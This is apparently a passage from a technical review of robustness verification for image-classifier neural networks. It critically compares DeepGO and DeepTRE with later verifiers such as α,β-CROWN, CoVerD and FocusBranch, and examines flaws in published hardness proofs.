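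The most thorough test used a small convolutional network trained on MNIST images shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels, with a test accuracy of 98.73%. Ruan and colleagues ran DeepTRE on 5,300 test images with ε = 0.25 and up to three free pixels. The average estimate was 1.97 after the first round and 2.1 at the end, so changing about two of the 196 pixels was enough, on average, to alter the label. The true average may be lower if some of the lower bounds are too high. The first round took less than 0.1 seconds per image on a laptop-class machine, so they suggested real-time use.

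The first-round average was within 7% of the final one, but the first estimate for a single image can be far off. For one image that Ruan and colleagues picked as a worst case, the bounds after the first round were 1 and 27, with a midpoint of 14. The second round narrowed them to 2 and 3, and the third gave 3.

They also tested a larger network, with a test accuracy of 99.16%, on 2,400 full-size images. DeepTRE stopped at t = 2. They report tight estimates for most images. Wu adds that the bounds need more computation to meet at this size, and that the larger network seems more robust than the small one.

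### Attacks, ImageNet and network design

When used as an attack, DeepTRE needs only its upper bounds, so the problems with the lower bounds don't matter. Ruan and colleagues compared it with five other tools on 1,000 test images, using one round and two values per pixel. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, it changed 2.62 pixels on average, the fewest of any tool, but the network it attacked was weak, with a test accuracy of 78.3%. On MNIST it did about as well as the two best rivals and ran 100 times faster than one of them. Running it in parallel on a GPU instead of on an ordinary processor made it 38 times faster on MNIST and 93 times faster on CIFAR-10.

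With a small change to its objective, DeepTRE can also generate test images that activate as many hidden units as possible. On CIFAR-10, these images activated 98.63% of the units, compared with 84.98% for the next best tool.

Ruan and colleagues compared five networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and called AlexNet the most vulnerable and VGG-16 the most robust. After one round on a picture of a kit fox, the estimate was 2 for AlexNet and 15 for VGG-16. AlexNet's bounds had met, so changing two pixels can change its classification of the picture. VGG-16's 15 is only the midpoint between its bounds. One round cannot prove that more than one change is safe, so the upper bound must have been about 28, and the true number could be anywhere from 2 to 28. The worst-case MNIST image had almost the same midpoint after one round, and its final value was 3. The figures therefore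 don't establish that VGG-16 is more robust than AlexNet, even on this picture.

Ruan and colleagues also used DeepTRE to look for rules for designing robust networks. They trained seven MNIST networks, named DNN-1 to DNN-7 like DeepGO's seven but unrelated to them, and tested each on 1,000 images, allowing up to two pixels to change. They concluded that having many convolutional layers reduces robustness, because DNN-6 was less robust than DNN-5. They also concluded that batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, may improve robustness, because DNN-3 was more robust than DNN-2.

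In the thesis, Wu describes networks with the same names, layers and accuracies as those in the IJCAI paper but draws the opposite conclusions. The robustness score rises from DNN-3 to DNN-6 as convolutional layers are added, and falls from DNN-2 to DNN-3 with batch normalisation. One possible explanation is that the IJCAI paper treated a lower score as more robust. Even if it were clear whether high or low scores mean more robustness, the comparison would have the same weakness as DeepGO's, because the networks differ in several ways at once. DNN-7, for example, has more convolutional, batch-normalisation and dropout layers than DNN-6, and a wider fully connected layer.

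## How the methods scale compared with other verifiers

DeepGO was meant to avoid the size limits of solver-based verifiers. To test this, Ruan and colleagues timed it on six small networks with two inputs and one output, and compared its running times with those for SHERLOCK and Reluplex. Each input ranged from 0 to 10, and the tolerance was 0.01.

| Layers | Neurons | SHERLOCK | Reluplex | DeepGO |
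|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.9 s | 1 min 55 s | 0.4 s |
| 1 | 200 | 2.4 s | 13 min 58 s | 1.0 s |
| 1 | 500 | 17.8 s | Timeout | 6.8 s |
| 1 | 500 | 7.6 s | Timeout | 5.3 s |
| 1 | 1,000 | 7 min 58 s | Timeout | 1.8 s |
| 6 | 250 | 9 min 48 s | Timeout | 15.1 s |

DeepGO was the fastest on all six networks, averaging about 5 seconds, while SHERLOCK's average was 36 times as long. Most of that gain comes from the last two networks, as DeepGO was only about twice as fast on the first four. The "nearly 100 fold" improvement over Reluplex probably understates the speedup, because it seems to divide Reluplex's average on the two networks it finished by DeepGO's average on all six. On those two networks, DeepGO was about 680 times faster.

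Ruan and colleagues copied the rival tools' times from the paper that introduced SHERLOCK instead of running the tools themselves. Those times came from a workstation with 23 cores, while DeepGO ran on a laptop, so the hardware favoured the rivals. A bigger concern is that Ruan and colleagues trained the six networks themselves, using the SHERLOCK group's data, so the tools may not have analysed the same networks.

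A network with two inputs is also close to the easiest case for DeepGO. With K = 1, a search over one of these inputs takes at most about 1,000 evaluations, and two nested searches take at most about a million. A third input would raise the limit to about a billion.

The other comparison used ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance networks on which Reluplex was first tested. Ruan and colleagues report running times only as orders of magnitude. DeepGO was about as fast as BaB, a method that repeatedly splits the problem and discards the parts it can prove safe, and faster than the other tools with published times. Those times also came from another paper and were measured on a different machine. Ruan and colleagues say DeepGO's main strength is its ability to handle large networks, rather than its speed on small ones.

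### Neurons or inputs

Adding neurons can make a solver exponentially slower, whereas DeepGO's running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs that may vary. At ten evaluations per search, analysing a shrunken MNIST image in which all 196 pixels may vary would take 10¹⁹⁶ evaluations. DeepGO therefore can't practically check whether a label stays the same when every pixel may change slightly, which is one of the most common questions in verification. It is better suited to large networks where only a few inputs vary.

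DeepGO's performance depends partly on the size of the network, although Ruan and colleagues write that it "is not dependent on the size of the network". Each evaluation runs the whole network, so it takes longer on a larger one. The Lipschitz constant K can also grow with depth, and doubling it can multiply the worst-case number of evaluations for eight pixels by 2⁸ = 256. In the timings above, DeepGO was slowest on the six-layer network, even though that network had only 250 neurons. One network is weak evidence, but depth may well have mattered more than the number of neurons.

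The paper's summary table lists DeepGO as working on networks with "millions of neurons", compared with about 300 for most rivals and 6,845 for SHERLOCK. The largest demonstration in the paper is much more modest, using a 19-layer network and 14-by-14-pixel images with eight free pixels. The paper leaves large ImageNet models to future work.

DeepAgn (Zhang et al., 2023) gives better evidence on network size. It applies the same nested search to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and pass information from each step to the next. If the sequence has a fixed length, DeepAgn can unroll the network into an ordinary network with one layer per step. The unrolled network is Lipschitz continuous if every step is. DeepAgn then uses binary search to find the largest change that leaves the label unchanged.

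DeepAgn took 254 seconds to analyze a simple recurrent network with 64 hidden units when the network read 4 steps, and 314 seconds when it read 56. For an LSTM, a recurrent network with a more elaborate memory, the time rose from 251 to 492 seconds. A sequence 14 times as long took at most about twice the time. The time rose far more steeply with the number of free pixels, and Zhang and colleagues report that this growth was exponential.

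Zhang and colleagues compared DeepAgn with POPQORN, a verifier that encloses a recurrent network's outputs between linear bounds. On one network, DeepAgn gave an average safe radius of 0.52 and POPQORN gave 0.02, while an attack found errors at an average distance of 0.84. POPQORN's bounds are known to be loose, but DeepAgn's larger figure is reliable only if its K is large enough. In a separate test, DeepAgn returned a false safe radius with K set to 0.1 and the correct one with K at 1 or more. Like DeepGO, DeepAgn can estimate K from measured slopes, which risks missing a narrow dip.

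The DeepAgn paper's comparison table lists DeepGO's features. Both tools need only the network's confidence values. They differ mainly in that DeepAgn also accepts recurrent and hybrid networks. In one demonstration, DeepAgn analysed a text reader that combines convolutional and LSTM layers, and found that changing six pixels turned the reader's output from "KEVIN" into "IKEVIN".

### What the hardness proofs establish

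No method is likely to avoid exponential growth altogether. Ruan and colleagues state in the long version of the DeepGO paper that the reachability problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly confirm any "yes" answer given a suitable hint. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no fast method exists for NP-complete problems.

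The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. It asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Ruan and colleagues build a network with one input per variable, where a positive number stands for true and a negative one for false. For the clause above, the network computes

ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) + ReLU(−c),

which is positive if at least one of the three parts is true. The final output w is minus the smallest of these clause sums, so it is never above 0. Ruan and colleagues claim that the formula is satisfiable exactly when w cannot reach 0.

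This is wrong because the network can reach 0 even when the formula is satisfiable. If every input is 0, then every clause sum is 0 and so is w, whatever the formula.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, trace the flaw to the step that replaces each real number with its sign. For example, −3 and −1 have the same sign, but adding 2 to each gives −1 and 1, which have different signs. They see no reason to doubt that the problem is NP-complete, but they do not repair this proof.

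The hardness part can be repaired by asking instead whether w can fall below 0, with each input ranging from −1 to 1. If some choice of values satisfies the formula, setting the inputs to 1 for true and −1 for false makes every clause sum at least 1, so w is −1 or lower. If w is below 0 at some input, every clause sum is positive there, and the signs of the inputs give a satisfying choice. The minimum of w is therefore at most −1 for a satisfiable formula and exactly 0 for an unsatisfiable one. Finding the minimum to within any tolerance below 0.5 would solve 3-SAT, so DeepGO's problem is at least as hard as 3-SAT.

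The other half of the proof is meant to show that the problem is in NP. Ruan and colleagues propose guessing which inputs to change and in what order, then optimising them one at a time. This procedure can get stuck before it reaches the minimum. An example is w(x, y) = |x − y| − 0.1(x + y), with both inputs between 0 and 1. From (0, 0), where w is 0, changing either input alone raises w, but w is −0.2 at (1, 1).

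Sälzer and Lange prove membership in NP differently, for networks of piecewise linear units, whose graphs consist of straight segments, as a ReLU's does. The hint gives the segment each unit is on. With those segments fixed, the network is linear, and a computer can quickly check whether a suitable input exists. Their proof also shows that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of piecewise linear units is bounded, however many inputs there are. But the problem remains NP-hard even with a single hidden layer and one output. The membership proof does not cover the sigmoid and softmax layers that DeepGO also accepts.

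In the appendix to the DeepTRE preprint, Ruan and colleagues give a weaker argument that computing the maximum safe radius is NP-hard. They count the evaluations in a complete grid search, about (1 + 1/ε)ⁿ for n pixels, or about 10¹³⁷ for a 14×14 image with ε = 0.25. But one slow algorithm doesn't show that a problem is hard. Sorting a list by trying every possible order is also very slow, even though much faster methods exist. The claim is probably true, because a network whose safe radius covers all n pixels gives every possible image the same label, and checking that is a reachability problem.

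### Bounds on every unit

The leading verifiers now rely on bound propagation, whose basic step avoids exponential cost in both neurons and inputs. Suppose that the number a arriving at a ReLU lies between −1 and 3. The output z then satisfies

s·a ≤ z ≤ 0.75·(a + 1)

for any slope s from 0 to 1. The verifier encloses every unit between two such lines and combines them, layer by layer, into linear functions of the input that lie below and above the network's output. Finding the minimum of a linear function over a box is easy, because each pixel can be set to its best value separately.

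The lines leave a gap at each unit, and the gaps can add up until the final bound is too loose to prove anything. α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025, reduces the gaps in two ways. It adjusts the slopes s to get the tightest final bound, and it splits undecided units into their "on" and "off" cases, where a ReLU is exactly linear. The number of cases can still grow exponentially, but good bounds let the verifier discard many of them together.

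These tools have largely overcome the two weaknesses that DeepGO was designed to avoid. α,β-CROWN handles sigmoid and max-pooling layers as well as ReLUs. The organisers' report on the 2022 competition already lists VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, among the test networks, with anything from one pixel to the whole image allowed to vary. The tools don't necessarily pass this test, but the network is much larger than those in DeepGO's experiments. DeepGO still has one practical advantage, because it can run without access to the network's weights. But without them it has no certified K, so it can't prove safety.

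### Proofs for a few changed pixels

Answering DeepTRE's question requires a further idea because the changed pixels can be anywhere in the image. A 28×28 image has about 16 billion sets of four pixels and 2.4 trillion sets of five. On images of this size, DeepTRE's grid search handled at most two changed pixels.

CoVerD, introduced by Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, checks much larger sets. If a network's label is safe when 34 particular pixels vary freely, it is also safe for every set of four among them. The task is then to find a collection of large sets, called blocks, that together contain every small one. For seven pixels, the seven blocks

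123, 146, 157, 247, 256, 345 and 367

contain all 21 pairs, so seven checks replace 21.

CoVerD submits each block to a bound-propagation verifier. If the proof fails, CoVerD splits the block into smaller ones that together still contain every set of the required size. Blocks of that size go to an exact solver. Larger blocks mean fewer checks but more failures, so CoVerD first tests random blocks to find the best size. In one run with four changed pixels, the verifier succeeded on 94% of blocks of 34 pixels but only 66% of blocks of 41. CoVerD chose a collection of 292,561 blocks with an average of 34 pixels. It made 659,326 checks, including those on blocks split after failures, and finished the proof in 23.5 minutes on eight GPUs without using the exact solver.

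On robust images, CoVerD was on average 2.8 times faster than its predecessor, Calzone, for four changed pixels and 5.1 times faster for five. It also proved some images robust to six changed pixels within 42 minutes. Shapira and colleagues believe that Calzone, published in 2023, was the first tool to give deterministic proofs of this kind. DeepTRE claimed to give such proofs in 2018, but its lower bounds are not sound.

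CoVerD's weakness is that it lets all the pixels in a block change at once, although an attack may change only a few of them. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) uses the limit on changed pixels when computing the bounds. In one of its examples, a unit computes 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃ and has the value 3.95 on the original input. Changing the three inputs can lower this value by at most 1.4, 3 and 11.55. If all three may change, the lower bound is −12. If only two may change, the verifier subtracts just the two largest drops and gets −10.6. In this small network, the verifier can prove a property with the tighter bounds that it cannot prove with the looser ones.

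The method provably gives the exact minimum of a linear function over all inputs with at most t changes. But the network is not linear, so the bounds are still often too loose to work alone. With a single changed pixel, they verified 94 of the 97 images that were safe for one MNIST network, but none of the 94 that were safe for the largest, and none at all for the Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) and CIFAR-10 networks. The method works much better combined with CoVerD's blocks. It made CoVerD between 1.24 and 7.07 times faster on its hardest tests, with a geometric mean of 3.16.

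*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem more flexibly. It can require some of the changed pixels to lie in a chosen group and let the rest be anywhere. With five changes, for instance, it can fix one pixel and let the other four be any of the remaining 783. Each such case covers about 15.5 billion sets of five pixels, and 784 cases cover all the possible sets. If the bounds for a case are too loose, FocusBranch fixes another pixel or shrinks the group. It samples cases beforehand to estimate which starting point will be fastest.

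Deng and colleagues tested FocusBranch on 740 combinations of network and image with five changed pixels, leaving out those with a known adversarial example. With a limit of 30 minutes per combination, FocusBranch proved 641 safe, compared with 375 for CoVerD with the tighter bounds and 100 for the original CoVerD. Part of the gain comes from processing many cases together on a GPU, which CoVerD with the tighter bounds cannot do. With six changed pixels, FocusBranch proved 367 of 646 combinations safe.

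Most of these networks have between a few hundred and a few thousand neurons. The largest network has 34,688, which is roughly the size of DeepTRE's full-size MNIST network. FocusBranch proved eight of nine images safe on the largest network against changes to three pixels, taking 13 minutes on average. DeepTRE's first round is much faster and can run on ImageNet networks, but the newer tools' proofs cover every possible pixel value and every competing label.
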